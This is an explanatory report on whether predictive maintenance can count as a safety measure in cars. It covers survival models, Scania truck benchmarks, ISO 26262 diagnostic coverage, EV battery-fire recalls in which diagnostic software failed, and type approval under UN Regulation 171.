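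The European Union may decide on Tesla's system sooner. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for a vote by member states, and Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France will vote in favour.

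## When can a predicted failure count as a safety measure?

Even an attentive driver cannot tell that a radar has lost a tenth of its range since last year, or that a chip in the braking computer is slowing down. Predictive maintenance could in principle find such faults before they cause harm. But a manufacturer that claims it as a safety measure in a safety case has to prove much more than one that uses it only to save customers money.

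### Saving money and preventing harm

Starter batteries in trucks are a typical case of maintenance that saves money. Krysander (2024), in *Data-Driven Survival Modeling for Predictive Maintenance*, describes research with Scania on predicting when they will fail. A dead battery can strand a truck, delay a delivery and spoil the cargo. The operator therefore replaces each battery at a chosen age, or when it fails if that comes first, and picks the age that minimises:

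expected cost = failures × cost of a failure + planned replacements × cost of a planned replacement

If a roadside failure costs €5,000, a planned replacement costs €500, and a battery has a 5% chance of failing before the next service, waiting costs €250 on average. It is therefore cheaper for the operator to leave the battery in, even though one such truck in twenty will break down. A model that predicts only half of all failures can still save money, because the failures it misses cost no more than they would have without it.

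Overestimating a model's performance is more serious in a safety case. The case might claim that faults in a steering computer rarely cause harm because a model predicts 90% of them in time. If the model predicts only 50%, it misses five times as many faults as the case claims. The manufacturer may also have left out a backup circuit because it relied on the prediction, which would make the car less safe than one with the backup circuit and no predictive maintenance.

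### How engineers train a remaining-life model

The training data are histories of parts, most of which have not failed. In Scania's Component X data, about nine in ten of the training trucks had no repair during the study. Statisticians call such records **censored** because they show only that the part lasted at least until the record ended.

Imagine 100 parts. Ten fail in the first year, and records for another 40 end after that year with the part still working. Of the 50 that remain, ten fail in the second year and 40 are still working when the study ends. There are three ways to read these data:

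- Using only the 20 failures suggests that every part fails within two years.
- Treating the censored parts as if they never fail gives a failure rate of 20% over two years.
- The Kaplan-Meier estimator multiplies the survival rates of the parts still under observation each year. That gives 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, or a failure rate of 28%.

*Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) warns that using only the failures skews the sample towards short lives and leads operators to replace machines too often. This is expensive but errs on the side of safety. It is dangerous to assume that censored parts, which had not failed when last observed, will never fail, because this makes parts look more durable than they are.

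The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that parts which drop out of the records would have lasted as long as those that stay. This assumption can fail, for example if owners sell trucks that are starting to give trouble. Kharazian and colleagues note that Scania receives repair records only from its own workshop network, so the data set includes only trucks with a complete service history. Trucks maintained elsewhere may wear differently.

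The result is a survival function, S, which gives the probability that a part lasts beyond a given age. For a part that is still working, the chance of failure in a coming period is:

1 − S(age + period) ÷ S(age)

If 72% of parts survive two years and 64.8% survive two and a half, a working two-year-old part has a 10% chance of failing in the next six months. Engineers can also convert the survival function S into a single estimate of remaining useful life, often the time by which half of such parts will have failed.

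A learned model fits a different survival function to each vehicle, based on its equipment and use. The battery data that Krysander describes cover about 100,000 trucks and 500 variables, with about 40% of the values missing. None of the signals reveals the battery's condition, so the model must rely on what happened to trucks with similar use. This limits its value for safety, because two trucks with the same equipment and use get the same prediction even if one of their batteries has a manufacturing defect.

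Many developers instead train a classifier to predict something simpler, such as whether the part will fail within a set period. Censoring affects these classifiers too, because a truck that was healthy at its last reading may have failed the following week. Yang and Iqbal (2025), in *Cost-Optimised Machine Learning Model Comparison for Predictive Maintenance*, therefore discard the last 48 time steps of every unrepaired truck. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) keeps such records by labelling each truck with whether it was repaired and when the repair or the end of observation came.

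### Scania's two benchmarks

Scania released its first public data set for a competition in 2016. It covered the air-pressure system, which supplies a truck's brakes and other systems. Competitors received 10 penalty points for each needless workshop check and 500 for each faulty truck they missed. Kharazian and colleagues point out that the data had no time dimension, so a model could classify trucks but not track a part's wear.

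The Component X data, released for a second competition in 2024, added truck histories. It sorts trucks into five classes, ranging from more than 48 time steps before failure to six or fewer. The penalty is 7 to 10 points for placing a truck in too urgent a class and 200 to 500 for placing it in too mild a class.

These penalties largely determine how the models behave. If a truck is either healthy or about to fail, with probability p of failure, calling it healthy incurs an average penalty of 500p points, and calling it urgent incurs 10(1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 2%, so a model that minimises the average penalty will flag a truck even when it is 98% likely to be healthy. *Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning for Scania Component X* bases its method on this idea. It classifies trucks only as healthy or at risk and uses Scania's table to set the alarm threshold.

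| Method | Penalty points, 5,045 test trucks | Most urgent trucks placed in the right class |
|---|---:|---:|
| Call every truck healthy | 56,100 | 0 of 60 |
| Call every truck urgent | 49,671 | 60 of 60 |
| Dimidov and colleagues | 37,733 | 51 of 60 |
| Kim and Kim | 36,314 | about 46 of 60 |

Dimidov and colleagues first presented their model in 2025. *Two-Stage LightGBM Framework for Cost-Sensitive Prediction of Impending Failures of Component X* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports what appears to be the lowest score published so far. Its method summarises each truck's last 20 readings, separates healthy trucks from faulty ones, then sorts the faulty ones by urgency.

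Kim and Kim's lower score does not make their model safer. They write that earlier methods cut costs at the expense of finding imminent failures, but the model of Dimidov and colleagues found more of these failures than theirs did, on both the validation and the test trucks. Needless checks account for 82% of the Dimidov model's penalty points, so another model can get a lower score by raising fewer false alarms, even if it misses a few more failures. The gap between the two scores is also slightly smaller than the spread of about 1,500 points in test scores when Dimidov and colleagues trained ten versions of their type of model.

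Both models are also poor at estimating how much time is left before a failure. Dimidov and colleagues' model correctly classified only one of the 82 trucks in the three middle classes. Kim and Kim also had almost no success with those classes. They attribute this to the penalties, which are at most 9 points for calling a middle-class truck urgent but at least 200 for underrating an urgent one. The most influential input to Dimidov and colleagues' model was how long the part had been in use, so some of the model's skill may be little more than replacing parts by age.

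Outsiders could not build a safety case on this Scania dataset. To protect commercial secrets, the company may have altered how often repairs appear in the data, and it does not disclose how long a time step is.

### Why the average error misleads

Researchers often judge remaining-life models by the average size of their errors. Suppose four parts each have 60 days left, and three models make the following predictions.

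| Model | Predictions in days | Average error | Parts that fail if replaced 14 days before the predicted date |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 10 days | 0 |
| B | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 10 days | 0 |
| C | 60, 60, 60, 100 | 10 days | 1 |

All three models have the same average error. Model A wastes some useful life. Model B is always late, but a 14-day margin compensates for that. Model C is exactly right three times out of four, but its one large error leaves a part in the car for 40 days after it should have been replaced.

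A formula long used with NASA's simulated jet-engine data penalises late predictions more than early ones, and large errors far more than small ones:

- early prediction: e^(days early ÷ 13) − 1
- late prediction: e^(days late ÷ 10) − 1

When the formula uses days instead of the original engine cycles, model A scores 4.6, B scores 6.9 and C scores 53.6. The formula ranks the models sensibly, but its scores don't directly measure safety. It is more useful to report the share of failures for which the alert came early enough to act on, along with the number of false alarms.

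If a model predicts the time by which half of similar parts will have failed, an owner who waits until then will be too late in half of all cases. A safety case should therefore use a much earlier time, such as when 1% will have failed. Conformal prediction can supply such a limit from a model's past errors, provided that engineers know when the parts in its calibration data failed. Yang and Iqbal report that survival models in an earlier Component X study came to overestimate failure times, which is dangerous because owners may then replace parts too late.

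Overall accuracy can be even less informative. *Remaining useful life classification of ECUs in trucks using a transformer encoder* (Nyström and Siwmark, 2025) describes work with Volvo to predict whether an engine's control computer would fail within three years. One of the simpler models was 82% accurate, compared with 81% for calling every record healthy, but it missed 335 of the 355 records from trucks that failed.

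### How much time the car has

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), technical report ISO/TR 9839, considers how predictive maintenance of safety-related electronic and electrical hardware could support a safety argument under ISO 26262. That standard does not explicitly discuss safety mechanisms of this kind, and has traditionally relied on avoiding faults in ageing hardware and assuming that failure behaviour stays constant. The report gives guidance and sets no requirements.

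The main concept is the **degrading fault**, an abnormal condition that worsens over time and can cause an error once it passes a critical threshold. For example, a solder joint with a hairline crack conducts normally at first, later loses contact when the car hits a bump, and finally fails completely. Ordinary wear that makes a part fail after its expected lifespan does not count, because it is not abnormal. A single bit flip caused by radiation does not count either, because it gives no warning.

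ISO defines a detection time, from the start of the fault until the mechanism detects it, and a reaction time, from detection until the car reaches a safe state or emergency operation. The sum must not exceed the time the fault takes to become capable of causing an error:

detection time + reaction time ≤ time until the fault can cause an error

If a fault becomes dangerous after 30 days, and the manufacturer needs 14 days to detect it and 21 to repair it, the repair comes five days too late. The prediction then fails as a safety measure, even if it was correct.

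| Response | Detection | Reaction | Total | Within 30 days? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Alert the owner and repair the part | 14 days | 21 days | 35 days | No |
| Detect sooner, then repair | 7 days | 21 days | 28 days | Yes |
| Detect, then disable the function at the next start | 14 days | 1 day | 15 days | Yes |

Disabling the function is more reliable than notifying the owner because it does not depend on the owner acting. A fleet manager may book a repair within three weeks, but a private owner can ignore an email for months. Disabling works well for lane-keeping assistance, since the driver can steer without it. It is less attractive for emergency braking, because the car loses some protection until the repair, and it is not an option for the ordinary brakes.

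The 30 days also need evidence. Fleet records show when a workshop replaced a part, but rarely when the fault began, so engineers usually have to cause the fault deliberately in a laboratory and watch it develop. The time will vary from one part to another. If one fault in ten becomes dangerous within 15 days, even the last response in the table handles at most about 90% of faults.

Delays in collecting data can use up much of the available time. Nyström and Siwmark averaged their readings by month because shorter intervals left too many gaps. A sign that appears on the first day of a month would then reach the model about 30 days later, after the deadline in the example has passed. A service that uploads data whenever the car starts, as General Motors' does for batteries, avoids most of this delay.

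### What ISO 26262 measures in hardware

The mechanism must meet the deadline, and the manufacturer must also show how many faults it handles. The measure for this in ISO 26262 is **diagnostic coverage**, the share of a hardware element's failure rate that a safety mechanism detects or controls. Engineers measure failure rates in FIT, or failures per billion hours of operation.

Diagnostic coverage feeds into two metrics. The **single-point fault metric** concerns faults that can cause a hazard on their own, either because no mechanism guards against them or because they fall in the share that the mechanism misses:

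single-point fault metric = 1 − failure rate of those faults ÷ total failure rate

The **latent fault metric** concerns hidden faults that do no harm until a second fault occurs. For instance, a circuit that should shut down a faulty processor may have stopped working, and nobody notices until the processor fails.

latent fault metric = 1 − failure rate of hidden faults ÷ (total failure rate − failure rate of faults that can cause a hazard on their own)

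The targets depend on the integrity level that engineers assigned to the hazard.

| Integrity level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---:|---:|
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% |

A braking computer might have a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT, of which existing mechanisms control all but 20. Its single-point fault metric is then 98%, which is enough for level C but not for level D, which requires 99%. If 15 of the remaining 20 FIT start as degrading faults, a predictive mechanism that handles 80% of these in time removes 12 FIT and raises the metric to 99.2%. A mechanism that handles only 60% removes nine FIT and raises the metric to 98.9%, just short of the target. The computer therefore meets the level D target only if the mechanism handles at least two-thirds of the degrading faults in time.

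Predictive maintenance is probably better suited to hidden faults, because a slow response matters less. If a protective circuit fails and the workshop replaces it after 35 days, the car is in danger only if the 1,000-FIT computer also fails during that time. Even if the car runs day and night, the chance of that is less than 0.1%.

The predictive mechanism can also have hidden faults. If a car's mobile connection breaks, or its owner cancels the data subscription, no alerts arrive, and the owner may assume that nothing is wrong. The car therefore has to check that the service is still working and respond if it is not.

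### Proving coverage with few failures

ISO 26262 commonly distinguishes low, medium and high diagnostic coverage, at 60%, 90% and 99%. Engineers can show that a model reaches one of these levels by testing it on failures held out of training. For 95% confidence, the model must predict six out of six failures in time for 60% coverage, 29 out of 29 for 90% and 299 out of 299 for 99%, by the same calculation as for miles without a failure. Any miss raises the number of failures needed. The failures must also be real and come from the same hardware, and makers of reliable parts have very few. Volvo's records contained 147 trucks whose engine computers had failed within three years and hundreds of thousands whose computers had not. Even if the developers had kept all 147 failures for testing and a model had predicted every one, the result would have shown coverage of only 98%.

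The results fall well short of that. Nyström and Siwmark's best model identified 24 of 30 failed computers, which supports a claim of about 64% coverage, but it also flagged seven of 57 healthy ones. Assuming, as they did, that a missed failure costs ten times as much as a needless replacement, the model did worse than flagging every computer. It also predicted failure within three years, so the results don't show whether a warning would arrive within a particular month.

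The Component X model of Dimidov and colleagues classified eight of the 60 most urgent trucks as healthy, which supports a claim that it detects at least about 77% of such trucks. To reach that detection rate, it also flagged 64% of the healthy trucks, too many for owners to take the alerts seriously.

A test on recorded failures can also overstate diagnostic coverage, because coverage concerns the hardware's whole failure rate, not only its most common fault. If 55 of 60 recorded failures came from cracked solder joints and five from ageing chips, a model could predict 52 of the 60 without predicting any chip failures.

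Acting on a predicted failure makes the prediction harder to check, because once a workshop has replaced the part, nobody can observe whether it would have failed. The manufacturer can partly solve this by examining the removed parts. Volvo already runs electrical tests on suspect engine computers to decide whether to reuse them, and similar tests could show which alerts were justified. To find failures the system missed, the manufacturer also has to investigate parts that failed without an alert.

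Laboratory tests can provide failure data that the fleet does not. Engineers can age chips quickly with heat, high voltage and repeated temperature changes, then check whether the mechanism raises an alert in time. This works best when the mechanism measures the ageing itself. A model trained on mileage and driving style cannot be tested this way, because a chip aged in a laboratory has no driving history. For now, a simple measurement of a known physical process is much easier to defend in a safety case than a classifier trained on fleet records.

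### Ageing cameras, radars and chips

UN Regulation 171 makes ageing part of the approval of Level 2 systems. UNECE defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise an object, allowing for sensor deterioration over the vehicle's lifetime. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on the range of a new sensor. If a system detects a stopped car at 120 metres when new and loses 2% of its remaining range each year, it detects the car at 89 metres after 15 years. A vehicle that brakes immediately at 7 m/s² could then stop in time from about 127 km/h, compared with 148 km/h when the system was new.

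The regulation also requires the system to detect failures such as a blocked or misaligned sensor, end the affected assistance safely and inform the driver. Together, the two rules separate expected wear from faults much as ISO's technical report does. The detection range should allow for a lens that slowly clouds over 15 years, but a seal that leaks and lets in moisture after two years is a degrading fault, which the car should detect.

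Radar range depends on the fourth root of transmitted power, so a radar that has lost half its power still has 84% of its range. Misalignment can be more serious. An error of one degree shifts the measured position of an object 100 metres away by 1.75 metres, half the width of a typical lane, so the car may brake for a vehicle in the next lane or fail to brake for one in its own. Software can check for misalignment by comparing the radar's measurements of guard rails and parked cars with the car's direction of travel.

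Camera wear is harder to judge because its effect on safety depends on the learned detector. Developers usually train detectors on images from cameras in good condition. If the windscreen is scratched or the lens slightly blurred, the detector may miss more pedestrians even when the image looks acceptable to a person. The manufacturer can test the detector on images from artificially aged cameras and set the wear limit at the point where the detector no longer meets its requirements. It can also track the average distance at which each car first detects other vehicles. That average drops with wear, but also in winter and on winding roads, so the software should compare cars driving in similar conditions.

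Chips have the best-understood ageing mechanisms. ISO cites an industry standard that describes 18 of them, with models that estimate how fast each one progresses. For example, transistors can gradually switch more slowly, current can displace the metal in the wiring, and repeated heating and cooling can crack the connections. Ageing matters for driver assistance because its computers often use processors with very small transistors, which fail in somewhat different ways from older designs.

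A chip that is slowing down often shows measurable signs before it causes errors. A signal has to cross part of the circuit before the next clock tick, and designers leave some time to spare. Suppose a test circuit on the chip shows that this spare time has fallen from 100 to 70 picoseconds in three years. At the same rate, it will run out in another seven years, after which the chip may start to make calculation errors. The car can order a replacement when 30 picoseconds remain, or reduce the clock speed to give signals more time. These errors tend to appear before the chip physically breaks, and in a detector, a single one might change a confidence score slightly or remove a pedestrian from the output. A mechanism that waits for complete failure would therefore react too late.

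## How well has software predicted battery fires in cars on the road?

The largest public test of failure prediction in cars involves batteries. Since 2020, several manufacturers have responded to fires in electric and plug-in hybrid cars with software that checks for early signs of a fault. They have to describe each remedy to NHTSA, so the agency's recall files also record cases where a car caught fire after it received the software.

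### How a short circuit develops inside a cell

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes, the anode and the cathode. A thin plastic film between them, the separator, lets lithium ions through but keeps the electrodes from touching. If the separator fails, the cell has an internal short circuit, in which current flows directly between the electrodes and heats the spot where they meet.

Battery weaknesses often originate in the factory. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-954* (2024) attributes the one in Ford's plug-in hybrids to uneven production at the cell supplier, Samsung SDI. The cathode can press on the separator or leave tiny defects in it, and the separator may later fail.

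How much warning the car gets depends on the electrical resistance of the short. The leakage current is the cell's voltage divided by that resistance, and the heat is the voltage squared divided by it. For a cell at 4 volts with a capacity of 60 ampere-hours:

| Resistance of the short | Leakage current | Loss of charge | Heat |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1,000 ohms | 0.004 A | 0.16% a day | 0.016 W |
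| 10 ohms | 0.4 A | 16% a day | 1.6 W |
| 0.1 ohms | 40 A | empty in 1.5 hours | 160 W |

A 1,000-ohm short produces far too little heat for a temperature sensor to detect, but it slowly discharges the cell, whose voltage drifts below that of its neighbours. If the voltage drops 8 millivolts for each 1% of charge, the drift is about 1.3 millivolts a day, or 38 in a month. Software can check for this drift while the car is parked. However, cars regularly drain the fuller cells to keep them all level, which hides the drift unless the software also tracks how much charge is drained. In a pack with cells connected in parallel groups of three, the other two cells share the loss, so the voltage drifts a third as fast.

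A short with a resistance of 0.1 ohms heats the cell quickly. A common type of separator melts at about 130°C, which enlarges the short. The cell's materials then react with each other and release more heat and gas, a process engineers call thermal runaway. The cell vents the gas, which may catch fire, and the heat can set off the cells next to it.

A short circuit that develops gradually may give weeks of warning, while a separator that tears suddenly may give minutes or none. The manufacturers' recall reports do not include typical warning times, so outsiders cannot check whether the software could detect a fault and react before it became dangerous.

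Most of these recalls also limit how far the battery can charge, because a fuller cell has more energy to feed a fire. The limit reduces the risk in every car that has it, including cars with faults the software would never detect.

### Chevrolet Bolt

General Motors (GM) first recalled 50,932 Bolts from model years 2017 to 2019 in November 2020, and limited their charging to 90% as an interim remedy. In late April 2021 it began what it called the final remedy. Dealers tested each battery, replaced any suspect modules (groups of cells), and installed software to warn owners if a module's performance changed.

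On 2 July, GM learned from a news report that a car with the final remedy had caught fire, and on 13 July it learned of a second. An examination confirmed the battery as the likely source of the first fire, but GM could not inspect the second car, so the cause of that fire is unknown. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-560* (2021), dated 23 July, replaces the final software remedy, then about three months old, with new battery modules for 50,413 cars. NHTSA's *GM Issues New Recall, Safety Instructions for 2017-19 Chevrolet Bolt Vehicles* (2021) adds one fire in a car with the interim remedy, and Safe Home Alabama's *Model Year 2017-2022 Chevrolet Bolt Recalls* relays a later count of three fires in cars with the final remedy.

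GM and its supplier LG traced the fires to two rare manufacturing defects in the same cell. They had at first believed only older Bolts were affected, but a newer one caught fire that same July. GM then used diagnostic software again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-650* (2023) covers 52,417 cars from model years 2020 to 2022. GM replaces the battery packs it thinks may contain defective modules and installs monitoring software in the rest of the cars.

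According to Chevrolet's letter to owners, the new software limits charging to 80% for a trial period of about 6,200 miles, then restores the full charge if it has found no anomaly. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would finish the trial in about six months. This precaution is sensible because the software can observe each battery for months before the car charges fully. The recall report mentions no fires after this update, but its chronology stops in August 2021, so it can't show whether the software works.

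Some Bolts may never have had the protection because dealers may not have installed the software correctly. These cars may fail to identify defective modules, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-481*. GM found more such cars after one customer's Bolt stayed limited to 80% charge, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-812*.

### Jaguar I-PACE

Jaguar's first software recall, in 2023, covered 6,367 I-PACEs after eight fires in the United States, InsideEVs reported. Autoblog's *Nearly 200 units of the Jaguar I-Pace recalled again* (2023) describes a second recall for 199 cars that should have received the software but had not.

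In 2024, three model year 2019 cars caught fire in the US after the update, one in January and two on consecutive days in July. Jaguar concluded that the software did not protect these cars well enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V633* (2025) covers 2,760 cars. Jaguar first limited their charging to 80%, then decided in November 2024 to buy them back. According to the report, another danger is that owners with the software "are under the impression that their vehicle is protected".

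In February 2026, Jaguar recalled 2,278 more US cars, from model years 2020 and 2021. It knew of no US fires among these cars after the software update, but it had received reports of fires from other countries. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V067* (2026) limits charging to 90% until Jaguar has a permanent remedy.

The same report suggests why prediction was difficult. Jaguar's software flags modules that show signs of a folded anode tab, a small metal strip that carries current out of the cell. Tests indicate that a folded tab can contribute to a short circuit, but that something else, which the supplier has not identified, probably has to go wrong too. Software that looks for folded tabs could therefore flag many cells that would never catch fire, and could miss fires that start in another way.

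### Ford and Jeep plug-in hybrids

Ford had three reports of batteries venting hot gas in Europe in 2024, and learned of a possible fourth that December. It recalled 20,484 Ford Escape and Lincoln Corsair plug-in hybrids in the US and promised software that would warn owners before any venting. If the software found an anomaly, the dealer would replace the battery pack.

By 5 November 2025, seven cars with the new software had vented, all of them Kugas, the European version of the Escape. Ford recovered the batteries from five, but heat had destroyed evidence of the cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V789* (2025) states that two of the cars still had usable data from the battery's control unit. The data from before the venting showed no anomaly that would have triggered the software in either car.

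The cells may have given no measurable sign, in which case no software could have predicted the failure from those sensors. Or they may have given a sign that better software could detect, but that was too weak for this software's threshold or of a kind it was not designed to find. Ford has not published the data that could show which explanation is correct.

Jeep's plug-in hybrids, which also have Samsung SDI cells, had the same problem on a larger scale. By October 2025 their manufacturer, FCA US, knew of 19 battery fires. Nine were in cars that already had diagnostic software from an earlier recall, and ten were in cars with cells that the earlier recall did not cover. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V741* (2025) describes the earlier software as "ineffective at detecting certain abnormalities". The new recall covers 320,068 Jeeps. FCA US told owners not to recharge their cars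 until it had a new remedy. The remedy it announced in December was again software, with a new battery if needed.

### Porsche Taycan

Porsche monitored many cars remotely before it installed software in them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-732* (2024) covers 27,527 Taycans from model years 2020 to 2024 in which Porsche had not found a battery anomaly. Some sent data continuously, so Porsche let their owners keep charging to 100% while it watched for changes. It had too little data on the others and told their owners to stop charging at 80%. In a parallel recall, Porsche replaced modules in cars whose data already looked abnormal.

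The final remedy for all of these cars is onboard software, installed after dealers check the battery and replace any suspect modules. If the software later finds an anomaly, it displays a warning and limits charging to 80%, then after a time to a lower level, "presumably 50%". The lower limit reduces the risk and gives drivers who ignore the warning a strong incentive to visit the dealer.

Porsche filed the report before it had installed the software, so the report contains no evidence about fires afterwards.

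The US recalls compare as follows.

| Cars | Number recalled | Fires or venting after diagnostic software | Next remedy |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Chevrolet Bolt, 2017–19 | 50,413 | Two alleged, later three | New modules |
| Jaguar I-PACE, 2019 | 2,760 | Three | Buy-back |
| Jaguar I-PACE, 2020–21 | 2,278 | None in the US, some reports abroad | 90% charge limit for now |
| Ford Escape and Lincoln Corsair, 2020–24 | 20,558 | None known in North America, seven Kugas in Europe | New software |
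| Jeep Wrangler and Grand Cherokee, 2020–26 | 320,068 | Nine | New software, and a new battery if needed |

### Was the software learned?

GM, Ford and Porsche do not state in their recall reports whether their software uses machine learning. GM calls its software "advanced", Ford's has an "enhanced capability to detect cell anomalies", and Porsche's uses "data analytics". All three descriptions could fit a neural network or a hand-written rule that flags any cell 30 millivolts below its neighbours. The failures therefore show how hard it is to predict these fires from the measurements a car makes, whichever method the engineers use, and are not evidence against machine learning in particular.

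In *Realistic fault detection of li-ion battery via dynamical deep learning* (2023), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a learned fault detector on more than 690,000 charging records from 347 electric cars. The detector is a network that learns to compress and rebuild charging data, much like the networks that recognise unfamiliar camera images. The researchers report that it outperformed earlier methods and reduced the expected cost of faults and inspections.

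The number of cars limits what such a test can show about false alarms. Even if all 347 cars had been healthy and the network had flagged none of them, by the 3/n rule the test would show only that the network flags fewer than about 0.9% of healthy cars. That could still mean almost 900 false alarms in a recall of 100,000 cars. The 690,000 records do not help much, because records from the same car resemble each other. A manufacturer would also have to test the network on cars and kinds of defect not in its training data, because a recall often involves a new defect.

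### The arithmetic of rare defects

Suppose that 10 of 100,000 cars have a defective battery pack, and that the software detects 90% of defective packs and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of healthy cars.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 defective packs | 9 | 1 |
| 99,990 healthy packs | about 100 | about 99,890 |

Only one alarm in twelve is genuine, even though the software is right about 99.9% of healthy cars. This is still a very good result for the manufacturer. If a pack costs $15,000, replacing the 109 flagged packs costs about $1.6 million, while replacing all 100,000 would cost $1.5 billion. But one defective pack stays on the road, and the car's owner gets no warning.

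The false-alarm rate must also be given for a stated period. If it is 0.1% per month and the alarms are independent, about 5,800 healthy cars will have had at least one false alarm after five years.

In their recall reports, manufacturers estimate much higher defect rates: 1% for the Bolt and the Ford hybrids, 2% for the Taycan and 5% for the Jeeps. At 1%, the same software would raise 900 genuine alarms and 99 false ones, so false alarms would hardly matter, but it would miss 100 defective packs. At 5%, about 16,000 Jeeps would be defective, and software that detects 90% of them would miss 1,600.

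Most defective packs never catch fire. FCA US knew of 19 fires, about one for every 840 Jeeps it estimates to be defective. Software could detect 90% of the defective packs and still miss most of the fires, if the packs that burn tend to be those that fail suddenly. A safety case therefore needs the detection rate for packs that go on to burn, which is very hard to measure. Ford has been taking apart packs that its software flagged and dealers replaced. None had vented, but nobody can know how many would have done so if they had stayed in the cars.

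### The case for software remedies

Manufacturers have good reasons to prefer software to replacing every pack. If 1% of packs are defective, replacing them all would discard 99 sound packs for every bad one, and factories may need many months to supply new ones. Software can protect cars during the wait. While GM was still building modules for the older Bolts, it offered diagnostic software with an 80% charge limit. Chevrolet told owners that with this software they could safely charge indoors overnight again.

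Software fixes can be slow to arrive, though. GM recalled the newer Bolts in August 2021, but many owners could not book an appointment for the final software until June 2023, according to Electrek (2023). Ford announced its second recall in November 2025 and approved the remedy in July 2026.

The stronger objection is that people give up other precautions when they trust the software. Suppose it prevents 80% of fires, but owners go back to charging in a garage overnight, where a fire is five times as likely to kill someone. The expected number of deaths is then unchanged, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. Jaguar's warning about owners who wrongly believe they are protected describes this risk. A manufacturer should therefore keep advising owners to park outside until it has evidence that the software works.

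Ford's latest remedy depends less on prediction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V091* (2026), which adds 25,237 vehicles to the recall, describes software meant to make short circuits less likely, detect anomalies, and limit venting if a short circuit happens. Ford's *High voltage battery cell internal short circuit* explains that the software reduces usable capacity as the battery ages, which could cut the electric range by about 12%. Owners no longer have to stop charging at 80%.

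This remedy is easier to defend than the first because part of the protection works even if the software never notices a fault. It is not guaranteed to prevent fires, since one Bolt caught fire with the interim remedy. Ford planned to write to owners from 31 August 2026, so the software has not been in use long enough to show whether it prevents fires.

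## What do regulators require before and after sale?

American law leaves it to manufacturers to decide whether a car is legal to sell, and the government intervenes if the car turns out to be dangerous. Ford could therefore send owners its new battery software without NHTSA's approval. In Europe, a manufacturer needs an authority's permission before selling a car.

### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

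Under type approval, a manufacturer sends documents and a sample vehicle to a government authority, which examines the documents and has the vehicle tested. If the authority approves the type, the manufacturer can build any number of cars to that design. For Level 2 systems, UNECE expects the authority to check production about once every two years, and the authority can withdraw its approval if the cars no longer match the approved type.

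Countries in the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement accept one another's approvals under the UN regulations they apply. According to the European Commission (2025), EU law incorporates these regulations, either as requirements or as alternatives to the EU's own rules. One authority's approval can therefore be valid in dozens of countries. This avoids much repeated testing, but the other countries then depend on that authority's ability to judge a learned component.

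American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the US law firm Sidley, notes that these standards must be specific and objective. A braking test with a fixed speed and target, such as those in FMVSS 127, fits that requirement, but it is hard to write such a test for everything a Level 2 system might meet on the road. No federal standard sets performance requirements for Level 2 systems as a whole.

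Defect law partly fills the gap. A manufacturer must recall a car with a safety defect even if the car meets every standard, and NHTSA can investigate when it suspects a defect. The main difference from type approval is that NHTSA has to build a case while the cars are in use, whereas in Europe the manufacturer has to persuade an authority before sale. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's visibility monitoring has been open since October 2024. But American manufacturers can send out a correction without waiting for permission, and a European authority can approve a system that later proves unsafe.

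### The document audit under UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 combines an audit, physical tests and reporting after sale, because no set of tests can cover every situation a Level 2 system will face. The audit starts with a formal package of documents describing the system's functions, sensor inputs, limits and safety concept, which the authority must keep available for at least ten years after production ends.

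The manufacturer retains its more sensitive analyses and lets inspectors read them, for example at its own offices, but outside researchers have no access. These confidential analyses are likely to include much of the evidence about a learned detector, such as its miss rates for different groups of pedestrians.

The authority checks that the hazard analysis covers malfunctions, cyber-attacks, foreseeable misuse by the driver, and situations in which a fault-free system misinterprets its surroundings. The last of these is a functional insufficiency, which ISO 26262 does not cover. Inspectors choose specific hazards and faults and check whether the manufacturer's explanation makes sense.

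UNECE rules require type-approval authorities to simulate a failure in at least one unit, such as a sensor or a computer, but bar them from simulating several failures at once in this check. A system that relies on radar to back up a camera could therefore pass without a test in which both fail together.

The audit also covers the company itself. The company must have a safety management system, which means defined responsibilities and procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risks throughout the product's life. It must also audit its own processes regularly and make sure its suppliers have similar arrangements. If another company supplies the detector, for instance, the carmaker needs a way to find out when the supplier has retrained it.

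The authority must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which UNECE defines as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable situations. The definition gives no crash rate or method of comparison. A fair comparison would need human crash figures for the same roads and conditions, and far more data from assisted driving than a manufacturer can collect before sale. At approval, the authority therefore mostly judges the quality of the manufacturer's reasoning.

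The manufacturer must also list any limits of the system that the car cannot detect, and justify why this does not make it unsafe.

### "Shall", "shall aim to" and "shall be designed to"

UNECE words the requirements in three ways, depending on how strictly a system can be expected to meet them and how an authority can check compliance.

| Wording | Example | What the authority can verify |
|---|---|---|
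| "Shall" | Continuously display the speed limit the system has determined | Whether the system does this in every relevant test |
| "Shall aim to" | Avoid a collision, or reduce its severity, when the system detects the risk | Whether the system usually succeeds, and whether there is a good reason when it does not |
| "Shall be designed to" | Respond to traffic lights and stop signs when making a turn | Whether the design and control strategy should produce this behaviour |

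A system that fails a "shall" requirement during the assessment does not comply. If it fails either of the other two types of requirement, the manufacturer can still obtain approval by showing why it failed and how the car remains free from unreasonable risk.

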